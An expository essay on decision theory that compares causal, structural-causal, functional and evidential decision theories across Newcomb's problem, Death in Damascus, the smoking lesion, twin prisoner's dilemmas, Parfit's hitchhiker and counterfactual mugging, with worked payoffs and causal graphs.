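U is utility, and d̃ is a particular rule. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision rule to both the agent's decision and the mechanism that produces the prediction, so setting the rule changes both. Here too, the agent chooses a complete rule without conditioning on observations, then applies it to whatever it sees. This makes the definition closer to the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer than to the formula they published.

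MacDermott and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma to explain what intervening on a decision rule could mean. An agent and its twin run identical source code on separate machines, and each must cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

If somebody tampers with the compiled program on the agent's machine, the agent's rule changes and the twin's stays the same, so defecting earns the agent $1,000 more whatever the twin does. This is an intervention in the physical sense of causality, which is also Pearl's. If the source code instead compiled differently on every machine, both rules would change together, and the agent would be choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues call this logical causality and take it to be the kind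 FDT uses.

Taking one box in Newcomb's problem doesn't require logical causality, because the predictor would have made a different prediction if the agent had physically had a different rule when she studied it. An agent that chooses decision rules by their physical effects therefore takes one box, but it still defects against the twin. MacDermott and colleagues call this theory updateless CDT. Their classification also includes a theory that uses logical causality but conditions on observations. They call it updateful FDT and know of no earlier version of it in the literature. Structural CDT, as reconstructed above, is close to it.

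### Supposing that a function had a different output

If the agent's function outputs "one box" for a certain input, it could not have output "two boxes" for that input, just as 6288 and 1048 could not have had a different sum. But to compare the possible outputs, the agent has to suppose each one in turn, and at most one of these suppositions can be true. The others are logical counterfactuals, which suppose that a fixed mathematical function has a different output from its actual one. There is no accepted theory of what follows from them.

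In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, uses this to argue that FDT could recommend anything. Suppose the function's actual output is a, because a has the better outcome. To evaluate b, the agent supposes that the output is b, which contradicts the definition of the function. The agent can then prove that b would bring a billion dollars, so b looks better than a. Schwarz makes the same objection, noting that by this reasoning, if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

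In the published formula, a change in Function affects only the variables downstream of it in the graph, regardless of what the agent could prove, so no billion dollars can appear. But somebody has to supply the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know how to construct one from observation and experiment, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Six years later, MacDermott and colleagues described the same gap. A CDT agent could in principle learn what it needs from a randomised trial, but nobody can yet say how an FDT agent could learn what would change if all copies of its source code compiled differently.

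Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People are also fairly good at judging how someone else's prediction of their behavior would have differed if they had been going to act differently.

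The comparison with mathematicians is most convincing while the answer is unknown. Someone who hasn't yet added 6288 and 1048 can give some probability to 7336 and some to 7436, and expect the two calculators to agree in either case. Once she has done the sum, she gives 7436 zero probability, so she can't condition on it. Similarly, an agent that has worked out its own decision can't condition on deciding otherwise. It could return to its earlier beliefs, but then the theory needs to specify which ones to use and how to recover them.

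MacDermott and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by conditioning on the decision rule instead of intervening on it. This theory, updateless EDT, needs only statistics about how agents with different rules fare. They think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only about problems that may be badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. It has a drawback for anyone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to EDT because, unlike FDT, it does not distinguish a predictor's dependence on the agent from a mere correlation.

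Schwarz also worries that an agent that supposes an impossible output would have incoherent probabilities, because it would presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic, which rules the supposition out. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from constraints on an agent's preferences and beliefs, applies to FDT as well as to CDT. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem assumes that supposing an act leaves the probabilities coherent.

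His other worry is that if FDT had recommended two boxes in Newcomb's problem, its advice in other problems might have been different too. An agent might then choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. The 2017 formula has a separate node for each input, so the agent can hold the other outputs fixed. Whether it should do so depends, again, on how the arrows should be drawn, which nobody knows.

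### A different kind of agent

Schwarz questions whether the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This might have been true, because there could be agents who choose A, whether or not they follow FDT. Barnett develops a similar idea into policy-based CDT. Its graph contains only physical events and the causal relations between them, and the agent intervenes on a node for its policy. When the agent chooses one box, it also chooses to have been the kind of agent that takes one box, which is what the predictor responded to.

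Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which the agent imagines replacing its decision function with each of several others, then acts as the best of them would. They reject it because the prediction is about the agent's actual function. For the prediction to match the act, the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating the actual function as if it behaved like the replacement, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

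This reply assumes that the predictor would still have studied the agent's actual function. If the agent had been of a different kind all along, the predictor would have studied a different function and made a different prediction, and nothing about that is impossible. The reply works better for copies, because the agent could have been different without its twin being different. Barnett handles this by reading the problem as stipulating that the twin uses the same function as the agent, whichever function that is.

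Such a stipulation is not natural for two agents that arrived at the same function independently, like the makers of the calculators on opposite sides of the universe. FDT's impossible supposition changes what both agents do, while Schwarz's changes what only one of them does. Someone interested in FDT because of predictors who have studied the agent could therefore avoid the logical difficulty by adopting Schwarz's supposition, but this would not work for someone who wants agents to cooperate with copies that have no connection to them.

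### Which processes compute the function?

Applying FDT also requires knowing which things in the world compute the agent's function. The philosopher William MacAskill has objected that it is indeterminate whether a physical process implements a given function. Suppose the predictor uses a machine that lights either a red lamp or a green one. The machine computes the agent's decision function if red means "one box" and green means "two boxes", but if the meanings are swapped, it computes a function that always gives the opposite answer. Nothing inside the machine determines what the colours mean.

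A defender of FDT can reply that this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose the red lamp triggers a mechanism that puts the million in the box. Whichever way we read the colours, the red lamp comes on when the agent's function outputs "one box", and the green lamp would have come on if the output had been different. The opposite function depends on the agent's function just as closely as a copy would, so the arrow to the box is the same on both readings.

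With enough freedom to assign meanings after the event, a more contrived reading could treat the movements of clouds as a computation of the agent's function. The agent would then have to treat the weather as something it controls. The obvious restriction is to fix the meanings in advance and require them to work for untried inputs. The predictor's machine would meet this requirement, but the clouds would not.

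The restriction doesn't help with approximations. A predictor who works from a personality questionnaire captures some of the agent's reasoning, more than one who looks at eye colour and less than one who runs a simulation. *Cheating Death in Damascus* requires the output of a decent but imperfect approximation to vary with the agent's own output. It concedes that this needs a theory of similarity between functions, which doesn't exist yet.

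An agent that doesn't know whether a predictor's method is similar enough can treat this as uncertainty about the graph. In a note, the 2020 paper gives a general formula that weights the expected utility under each graph by the probability that the graph is correct. With a million dollars in the opaque box, a 0.1% chance of dependence is about enough to favour taking one box. With only $1,500 in it, taking one box is better by $470 if the prediction depends on the agent's function and worse by $1,000 if it doesn't, so the probability of dependence must be above 68% to favour one box. But the agent can only have such a probability if there is a fact about which graph is correct, and MacAskill objects that there may be no such fact.

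## Problems on which the two theories agree

In Newcomb's problem, structural CDT and FDT both value taking one box at $990,000 and taking both boxes at $11,000, because the prediction is downstream of whichever node the agent sets. Temporal CDT always values taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking one.

EDT also prefers one box, but only if the agent is at least slightly unsure what it will do. An agent certain it will take both boxes assigns probability zero to taking one, which leaves Pr(o | a) undefined for that act. Yudkowsky and Soares object that extreme beliefs about its own act can therefore lead an EDT agent to do anything. An intervention replaces the equation for the act, so it works even if the act had probability zero. Structural CDT and FDT agents can ignore their predictions of their own acts. A temporal CDT agent can also do so in Newcomb's problem, but not when it is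 trying to avoid someone who has predicted where it will go.

### Death in Damascus

A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man can stay where he is or flee to Aleppo. Death wrote down yesterday the city where he expected to find the man, and he must go there. If the man is in the other city, he lives. In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the man values his life at $1,000, the journey costs $1, and Death is never wrong. Suppose instead that Death is right 99% of the time. The man then survives one time in a hundred, wherever he goes:

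- Staying is worth 0.01 × $1,000 = $10.
- Fleeing is worth 0.01 × $1,000 − $1 = $9.

These values hold under both structural CDT and FDT, because in each theory's graph Death's destination is downstream of the variable the man sets. Under both theories, he should stay.

Under temporal CDT, the value of each option depends on the probability p that Death wrote down "Damascus". Staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − p) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × p − $1, so fleeing is better whenever p is above 0.5005. Suppose the man is 90% sure he will stay. Then p is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, which makes staying worth $108 and fleeing worth $891. But if he becomes sure that he will flee, p falls to 0.01 and staying looks far better, so he has a reason to change his mind whichever city he settles on.

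James Joyce proposes that the man treat each calculation as evidence about what he will do. Fleeing looks better at the start, so he becomes a little more confident that he will flee, revises p and calculates again. He stops when he is about 50.05% confident of staying, at which point both options are worth $499.50. Joyce thinks the man may then do either. Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar solution, thinks CDT determines only what the man should believe at this point, not what he should do.

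The man now values both options at almost $500, although he knows he has only a 1% chance of surviving. This wouldn't matter much if it only made him waste an occasional dollar on a journey to Aleppo, but it matters more in Arif Ahmed's Random Coin problem, where the journey is free and a stranger offers to sell him a coin for $1. Death can't predict how this coin will land, so a man who uses it to pick his city has an even chance of surviving. Buying the coin is therefore worth $500 − $1 = $499. Under temporal CDT, at least one of the two cities is always worth $500 or more, so the man doesn't buy the coin and almost certainly dies. Under structural CDT and FDT, each city is worth $10 without the coin, so he buys it.

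*Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so it adds a problem in which the best option is causally dominated. Death is again infallible, and the man can travel to Aleppo for free or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If he dies there, he can talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to him, so he gains $500 overall. If he climbs and Death goes elsewhere, he survives but is $1 worse off overall.

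| | Death goes to Aleppo | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Man stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Man climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities are better than Olympus in every column, so temporal CDT rules out the climb. But Death will be wherever the man goes, so he gets $500 on Olympus and nothing in either city. Structural CDT and FDT both recommend climbing. Someone who takes both boxes even when the predictor is infallible already accepts that an agent can do better by choosing a dominated act, so this example probably won't change his mind. It is harder to explain why a man facing almost certain death should refuse to pay a dollar for an even chance of survival.

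### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, EDT seems to go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an arterial lesion that makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

Suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. On average, people who refrain get $990,000 and smokers get $11,000, the same as one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same probability model for an EDT agent in both problems and change only the variable names. An EDT agent therefore refrains from smoking.

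A temporal CDT agent smokes, because smoking doesn't affect the lesion. If half the population has the lesion, the agent has an even chance of avoiding cancer under either intervention, so smoking is worth $501,000 and refraining $500,000. In structural CDT's graph, arrows run from the lesion to smoking and to cancer, but none runs from smoking to the lesion, so the values are the same and the agent also smokes.

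FDT also recommends smoking, but its graph is more complicated. The lesion can change which mathematical function a brain computes, but not that function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give the agent one of two utility functions. An agent with the lesion values smoking at $1,000, and an agent without it values smoking at −$1. Each utility function leads to a different decision function, and the agent doesn't know which one it is using. Suppose it sets the output of the smoking lover's function to "smoke". This doesn't change the probability of the lesion, p, and it produces an extra $1,000 only if that function controls the act. Smoking is therefore better by p × $1,000. If p is one half and people without the lesion refrain, smoking is worth $500,500 and refraining $500,000. Under structural CDT, the advantage of smoking is twice as large because the agent sets the act itself,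 whichever function would otherwise have controlled it.

Ellery Eells objected that it is unrealistic for agents not to know their own desires. A woman who has the lesion can usually tell that she craves a cigarette. Once she knows this, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so even EDT lets her smoke. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Yudkowsky and Soares accept it and add that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion for an EDT agent to worry about. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem. It nevertheless remains a standard example, and *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) uses it to represent the class of problems in which CDT does better than EDT.

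Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic ray problem illustrates a similar point without hidden desires. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would have done, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If an EDT agent expects to take the $1, it treats taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit it and that it will lose $900 overall, so it takes the $1. Structural CDT and FDT agents take the $100, since their decisions don't affect whether a ray hits them.

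### Does the axiom separate a lesion from a predictor?

Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion can have the same statistics, so statistics alone can't justify drawing an arrow to the prediction but not to the lesion in structural CDT. On the reconstruction of Raghavan's axiom, the justification is that if the agent's deliberation had led to a different decision, the prediction would have been different but the lesion would have been the same.

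We can't get this reason from the agent's perspective alone. The agent at the boxes can't look up its disposition, which helped to justify using one node for both its disposition and its choice. But a smoker in this problem can't look up whether she has the lesion either. If the people with the lesion are exactly the people who smoke, we could merge Lesion and Smoking in the same way. The merged graph would have an arrow from smoking to cancer, and according to structural CDT, she should not smoke.

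To prevent this, the axiom has to distinguish the agent's reasoning from the causes of that reasoning. The predictor studied the agent's habits of reasoning, which would have had to be different to produce a different choice. The lesion, a defect in an artery, influences the smoker's reasoning by making cigarettes attractive, but she could have thought harder about what smoking was worth to her and decided against it with the same defect. The axiom separates the two problems as long as the lesion leaves her able to refrain. If it didn't, her deliberation would make no difference and advising her would be pointless.

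Some traits are hard to place on either side of this distinction. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button problem, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. It would like a world without them, but it is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and it would much rather live with psychopaths than die. *Cheating Death in Damascus* treats psychopathy as a set of dispositions to act in certain ways. The output of the agent's decision function then affects whether it is a psychopath, and FDT recommends not pressing. A note mentions the alternative that psychopathy bypasses the agent's reasoning and partly controls its acts directly, as a lesion might. Structural CDT requires the same choice of graph, so we have to decide what psychopathy is before we can apply either theory.

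When structural CDT includes no arrow to a trait, it also has temporal CDT's instability. This causes no trouble in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is worth $1,000 more whatever the probability of the lesion. It does cause trouble in Joyce's Murder Lesion problem, where an agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A hit is worth 10, a miss is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss, while 10% of those without it shoot and always hit.

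Before considering what it is likely to do, the agent values shooting at 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. If it concludes from this that it will shoot, the probability that it has the lesion rises to two thirds, and the value of shooting falls to about −17. If it then concludes that it will hold fire, the probability falls to about 5%, and the value of shooting rises to about 8. Like a temporal CDT agent, a structural CDT agent that treats its own inclinations as evidence has no stable choice here.

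For FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus* notes that the problem does not specify how the lesion and the decision function jointly produce the act. In the version the paper analyzes, the agent sometimes shoots or holds fire automatically, whatever FDT recommends. The calculation counts only the cases in which FDT's recommendation controls the act. The probability of the lesion in those cases is still 20%, so shooting is worth 2 and FDT recommends it. The paper concedes that agents who shoot may do worse on average than agents who don't, but attributes this to factors outside FDT's control. A structural CDT agent could use the same model if its Choice node represented the conclusion of its deliberation instead of the movement of its finger.

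### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent and its twin run the same program on separate machines. The agent's four possible payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, temporal CDT recommends defecting for the extra $1,000. Because both twins compute the same function, FDT assigns $1,000,000 to cooperating and $1,000 to defecting, so it recommends cooperating. Schwarz describes FDT's advice the same way.

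Structural CDT's advice depends on which of two graphs the agent draws. This graph permits cooperation:

- My choice → Twin's choice
- My choice → Payoff
- Twin's choice → Payoff

And this one forbids it:

- Program → My choice
- Program → Twin's choice
- My choice → Payoff
- Twin's choice → Payoff

Structural CDT can cooperate in the graph where intervening on the agent's choice also changes the twin's choice, and the values there are the same as FDT's. In the other graph, the intervention cuts the arrow from the program to the agent's choice and doesn't change the twin's choice, so defecting is better by $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues draw a similar pair of graphs. Their causal decision theorist uses the one with the common cause, and their functional decision theorist uses the one in which the agent's policy affects its twin's policy. The abstract of *Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps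 using Structural Causal Models* doesn't name the canonical problems on which structural CDT does better, so it doesn't show whether the twin problem is one of them.

Under the reconstructed axiom, the agent asks whether its twin would have chosen differently if the agent's deliberation had come out differently. The twins' choices match because somebody copied one program onto two machines, not because either twin has studied the other. Editing the program before it was copied might have changed both choices, but editing only the agent's copy afterwards would not have changed the twin's choice.

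These two edits resemble the two experiments on Newcomb's problem, where the experimenter intervenes before or after the predictor studies the agent. A structural CDT agent takes one box because it imagines a change early enough to reach the predictor. It seems to have as much reason to imagine a change early enough to reach its twin, which favours cooperating. However, the agent's habits of reasoning led to the prediction, whereas its copy of the program did not produce the twin's copy, since both came from an original. If that original counts as a cause of the agent's reasoning, it is like the lesion, and there should be no arrow to the twin. To justify the arrow, the agent has to regard the program as its own reasoning running in two places, which is very close to FDT's view of the agent.

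Even that view may not make the two theories agree if the programs have no common origin. Suppose two engineers who have never heard of each other happen to write identical programs. An edit by either engineer would change only one program, so an agent that reads the arrows in its causal graph as claims about physical changes should defect. FDT still recommends cooperating, because the two programs compute the same function. Structural CDT can recommend cooperating only if it also counts logical causality, which Raghavan's abstract doesn't mention.

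Cooperation also requires each twin to draw an arrow from its own choice to the other's. Together, the two arrows form a loop, which ordinary causal graphs don't allow. MacDermott and colleagues mention mutual causation between the policies as an alternative, but choose to model the world from one agent's point of view. Structural CDT can do the same, since it already lets people in different positions draw different graphs. But this makes it harder to treat an arrow as simply describing how the world works, since each twin's graph leaves out an arrow that the other's includes.

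As in Newcomb's problem, the large payoffs mean that an agent unsure whether its opponent is a copy should cooperate if the probability of dependence is above 0.1%. If mutual cooperation paid $2, mutual defection $1, lone defection $3 and lone cooperation nothing, the probability would have to be above 50%.

### Why the advice matches

The table gives both theories' verdicts, listing the value of the better act first. The predictor and Death are right 99% of the time, half the population has the lesion, and the twin is an exact copy.

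| Problem | Temporal CDT | Structural CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes; better by $1,000 | Take one box; $990,000 against $11,000 | Take one box; $990,000 against $11,000 |
| Death in Damascus | No stable choice | Stay; $10 against $9 | Stay; $10 against $9 |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke; $501,000 against $500,000 | Smoke; $501,000 against $500,000 | Smoke; $500,500 against $500,000 |
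| Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect; better by $1,000 | Cooperate, $1,000,000 against $1,000, if the graph has an arrow to the twin's choice; otherwise defect | Cooperate; $1,000,000 against $1,000 |

In problems with a predictor or a twin, a path runs from the node the agent sets, through the other party's act, to the payoff. FDT's graph has separate nodes for Function and Choice, but we can merge them if the agent always does what its function outputs. This gives structural CDT's graph, provided that structural CDT draws the arrow to the other party's act. In the smoking lesion problem, neither graph has a path to cancer from the node the agent sets.

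The theories still explain these paths differently. In structural CDT, as reconstructed here, the path to the prediction exists because the predictor studied the agent's habits of reasoning. This explanation works less well if the prediction was made before the agent existed. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Death in Damascus, the world is deterministic and Death makes his predictions from a detailed observation of its past state. Suppose he predicted the man's choice before the man was born. Death could then study only the ancestors and surroundings that would eventually produce the man's habits of reasoning, and these are causes of his reasoning, as the lesion is of the smoker's. A structural CDT agent could reply that Death still had to work out how the man would reason, so a different conclusion by the man would have meant a different prediction. FDT can explain the link more directly,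 because Death's calculation models the man's decision function no matter when Death carried it out.

The agreement also depends on what the agent has observed. In Newcomb's problem, the agent hasn't seen anything that depends on the prediction. In Death in Damascus, the man has heard Death's announcement, and a structural CDT agent conditions on it while an FDT agent does not. This difference doesn't affect the agreement, because Death would have made the same announcement whichever city Death had written down.

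More generally, suppose the agent makes an observation that had probability k. FDT's value for an act is k times the act's average value in cases where the agent makes that observation, plus a contribution from the other cases. If the choice of act affects neither k nor the other cases, FDT ranks the acts in the same order as a theory that conditions on the observation. If Death had instead told the man which city he had written down, k would have depended on what the man would do on hearing it, and the two theories could have ranked his options differently.

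## Choosing after the result of the prediction is seen

In Transparent Newcomb, both boxes are clear, so the agent can see whether the million is there before it chooses. The predictor put the million in the second box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box if it saw the million there. She is right 99% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit the problem to Gary Drescher, ask what the agent should do if it sees the million.

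An agent that conditions on seeing the million compares $1,000,000 for one box with $1,001,000 for both, and takes both. Temporal CDT and EDT both recommend this. EDT recommends one box when the box is opaque because taking one box is evidence that the million is there, but an agent that can already see the million gets no such evidence from its choice.

Agents that reason this way seldom see a full box, because the predictor usually foresees what they would do with it. We can compare how agents fare on average by evaluating complete decision rules from before the agent looks:

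| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

The best rule has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Always taking both boxes has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The response to an empty box matters little, because it doesn't affect the prediction and only $1,000 is at stake.

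An FDT agent takes one box even when it can see the million, because it keeps the probabilities it had before it looked. By those probabilities, taking one box is worth at least $990,000 and taking both is worth at most $11,000, whatever the agent would do with an empty box. The agent imagines that if it took both, it would probably have seen an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence because they think an agent should allow that it might have observed something else if it had acted differently.

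Unlike Death's announcement in Damascus, seeing a full box depends on what the agent would do. The probability of seeing a full box is 0.99 if the agent would take one box and 0.01 if it would take both. An agent that conditions on the full box ignores this difference.

### A loop in the causal graph

In the opaque version of the problem, structural CDT's graph has an arrow from Choice to Prediction. If the box is transparent, the agent's choice can also depend on what it sees, which adds an arrow from Prediction to Choice. As with the twins' choices, the two arrows form a loop, so this isn't an ordinary causal graph.

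The loop can leave the problem without a definite answer. Suppose the predictor predicts the agent's act and is never wrong, so that Prediction = Choice. An agent that takes one box only when it sees the million follows the equation Choice = Prediction. Both equations hold if the box is full and the agent takes one box, and also if the box is empty and the agent takes both. The model doesn't determine which happens. An agent that takes one box only when the million is missing follows Choice = 1 − Prediction instead. Then no situation satisfies both equations, and any prediction is wrong.

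MacDermott and colleagues point out that this difficulty is not really about causation. Suppose we claim only that the predictor fills the box in 99% of the cases where the agent takes one box, and leaves it empty in 99% of the cases where it takes both. An agent that always falsifies the prediction makes that claim false as well. The philosopher Christopher Meacham forbids agents to follow such rules. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to let the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule instead of its decision:

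- Rule → Prediction
- Rule → Choice
- Prediction → Choice
- Prediction → Payoff
- Choice → Payoff

This graph has no loop. An agent that would take both boxes if the second was full, but only the second if it was empty, usually sees an empty box and gets nothing. Its choice doesn't falsify the prediction, which was about what it would do if the box was full.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, notes that CDT needs a causal graph with a single node for the agent's action. In Transparent Newcomb, the predictor considers what the agent would do if it saw a full box, and the agent acts later, after looking. One node can't easily represent both.

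### Choosing a rule and ignoring the observation

An agent can depart from temporal CDT by choosing a rule instead of an act, by not conditioning on its observation, or both. Transparent Newcomb illustrates why MacDermott and colleagues require both changes. The table gives the values of taking one box and taking both boxes for an agent that sees a full box. It uses the graph with a node for the rule, and p is the probability the agent assigned to the box being full before it looked.

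| | Conditions on the full box | Doesn't condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses an act | $1,000,000 against $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 × p against $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
| Chooses a rule | $1,000,000 against $1,001,000 | $990,010 against $11,000 |

Choosing a rule isn't enough by itself, because an agent that conditions on seeing the full box has the million whichever rule it chooses. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) shows this more generally for agents that make a series of choices. If a causal decision theorist conditions on everything that has happened so far, intervening on its policy gives the same advice as intervening on its next act.

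Ignoring the observation isn't enough to favor one box either. Intervening on the act cuts the arrow from Rule to Choice, so the prediction stays the same and taking both boxes is better by $1,000. If the graph instead has structural CDT's arrow from the act to the prediction, an agent that ignored its observation would value one box at $990,000 and both at $11,000. Intervening on the act would also remove the loop in that graph, because it deletes the arrow from the prediction to the act.

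An agent can make both changes without accepting FDT's view of mathematical functions. MacDermott and colleagues point out that updateless CDT takes one box in Transparent Newcomb, just as it does when the box is opaque. Updateless EDT does too, because agents with the rule "take one box if it is full" nearly always find a full box. FDT's advice in this problem therefore comes from updatelessness rather than from its special notion of dependence.

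### Intervening first or updating first

A structural CDT agent looking at a full box is in the same position as the patient with the crystal ball, because its graph puts the box's contents downstream of its choice. Its decision can depend on whether it accounts for the full box before or after it imagines a different choice. The abstract of *Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* doesn't specify an order. The results for structural CDT in the rest of this comparison are therefore derived from the general rules for structural causal models, and Raghavan's own theory may differ.

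To avoid the loop, suppose the agent sets a variable called Response, which is the conclusion its deliberation reaches about a full box. Response is 1 if the conclusion is to take one box and 0 if it is to take both. The equations are:

- Response = Disposition, where Disposition is a background variable
- Prediction = Response, except that one time in a hundred the predictor makes a mistake and it takes the opposite value
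- Payoff = $1,000,000 + $1,000 × (1 − Response) if Prediction is 1, and $1,000 if Prediction is 0

The last equation assumes that the agent takes both boxes if the second is empty.

Suppose the agent intervenes first and then conditions on the full box. Setting Response to 0 makes a full box very unlikely, but conditioning then discards every case in which the box is empty. The predictor made a mistake in all the remaining cases, and the agent gets $1,001,000. Setting Response to 1 and then conditioning gives $1,000,000, so the agent takes both boxes. This is the standard reading of CDT's formula, E(V | do(a), OBS = x), and structural CDT uses it too unless it specifies something else.

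If the agent updates first, it follows the order that Wu takes from Pearl. It sees the full box and revises the probabilities of its own disposition and of a mistake by the predictor. It then sets Response and recalculates everything downstream, including the contents of the box.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) offers a helpful way to think about updating first. He treats an agent as one complete set of values for a model's background terms. To work out what would have happened if this agent had acted differently, we keep all those values and replace only the equation for the act. An observation helps the agent discover which set of values is its own.

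Suppose the agent initially gave itself an even chance of being disposed to take one box. Correct predictions account for 99% of full boxes, so the probability that the prediction was wrong is still 1% after the agent sees the million. Setting Response to 1 gives an expected $990,010 and setting it to 0 gives $11,000, the same values as under FDT, so the agent takes one box.

The match with FDT depends on the agent's earlier beliefs about itself:

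| Earlier probability that it would take one box | Probability of a mistake, given a full box | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | $500,500 | $501,000 |
| 0 | 1 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

An agent that was certain it would take both boxes infers from the full box that the predictor made a mistake. It holds that mistake fixed when it imagines taking one box, so it concludes that the predictor would have wrongly expected it to take both and left the box empty. It therefore takes both. An agent that was certain it would take one box does so. The choice switches from both boxes to one when the agent's earlier probability of taking one box rises past about 1%. An FDT agent's choice doesn't depend on this earlier probability, because it uses the original 1% chance of a mistake.

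Both orders have a drawback for structural CDT. An agent that intervenes first can't benefit from the arrow to the prediction once it has seen the result. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before it chooses. A temporal CDT agent doesn't care whether it looks, since it will take both boxes anyway. But a structural CDT agent that intervenes first would take one box if it didn't look and both if it looked and saw the million. If the predictor can foresee this, the agent does better not to look.

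An agent that updates first keeps the benefit of the arrow, but it has to suppose that the million it sees might not have been there. If it is willing to suppose this, it is hard to see why seeing the million should have changed its probabilities at all.

A temporal CDT agent doesn't face this choice in Transparent Newcomb. Its act doesn't causally affect the contents of the box, so it takes both boxes under either order.

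### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit's hitchhiker replaces the predictor with a driver and the full box with safe arrival in the city. Suppose rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller, the payment is $1,000, and the driver is right 99% of the time about whether he will pay. From the desert, the two rules have these values:

- Paying on arrival is worth 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010.
- Not paying is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

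Each value is $1,000 lower than the value of the matching rule in Transparent Newcomb. The difference disappears if we also count the $1,000 in the traveller's bank account, which he would still have if the driver left him behind. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat paying the driver as equivalent to taking one box.

Once the traveller is in the city, paying is worth $999,000 to him and refusing is worth $1,000,000. Under temporal CDT and EDT, he should refuse. The same is true under structural CDT if he intervenes first, even though its graph has an arrow from his response to the driver's judgement. Refusing makes his arrival very unlikely, but he then considers only the cases in which he arrived, and in those refusing saves him $1,000.

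If the traveller updates first, and had thought he was about as likely to pay as not, he values paying at $989,010 and refusing at $10,000, so he pays. This requires him to suppose, while standing at the cash machine, that he would probably be dead if he were going to refuse. An FDT agent supposes the same thing, but its reasoning doesn't depend on its earlier estimate of how likely it was to pay.

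Many people think the traveller should pay but that an agent in Transparent Newcomb should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that framing explains this, because the description of Transparent Newcomb draws attention to the money left behind, and the traveller's problem to a death in the desert. They also mention that refusing to pay means betraying somebody who saved your life. However, a traveller who cares about that may pay the $1,000 even if he follows temporal CDT. To compare the theories, we have to assume that he cares only about his survival and his money.

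### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor who is never wrong tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this. The coin has landed heads, and she asks for the money.

Before the toss, paying on heads has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of $0. An FDT agent uses this comparison even after seeing the coin, so it pays. An updateless CDT agent also pays, because the predictor's forecast depends on the rule the agent physically has.

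A structural CDT agent refuses to pay, whichever order it uses. Its response affects the prediction but not the coin, so once the agent takes account of the coin, it holds heads fixed whichever response it considers. The prediction affects its payoff only on tails, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

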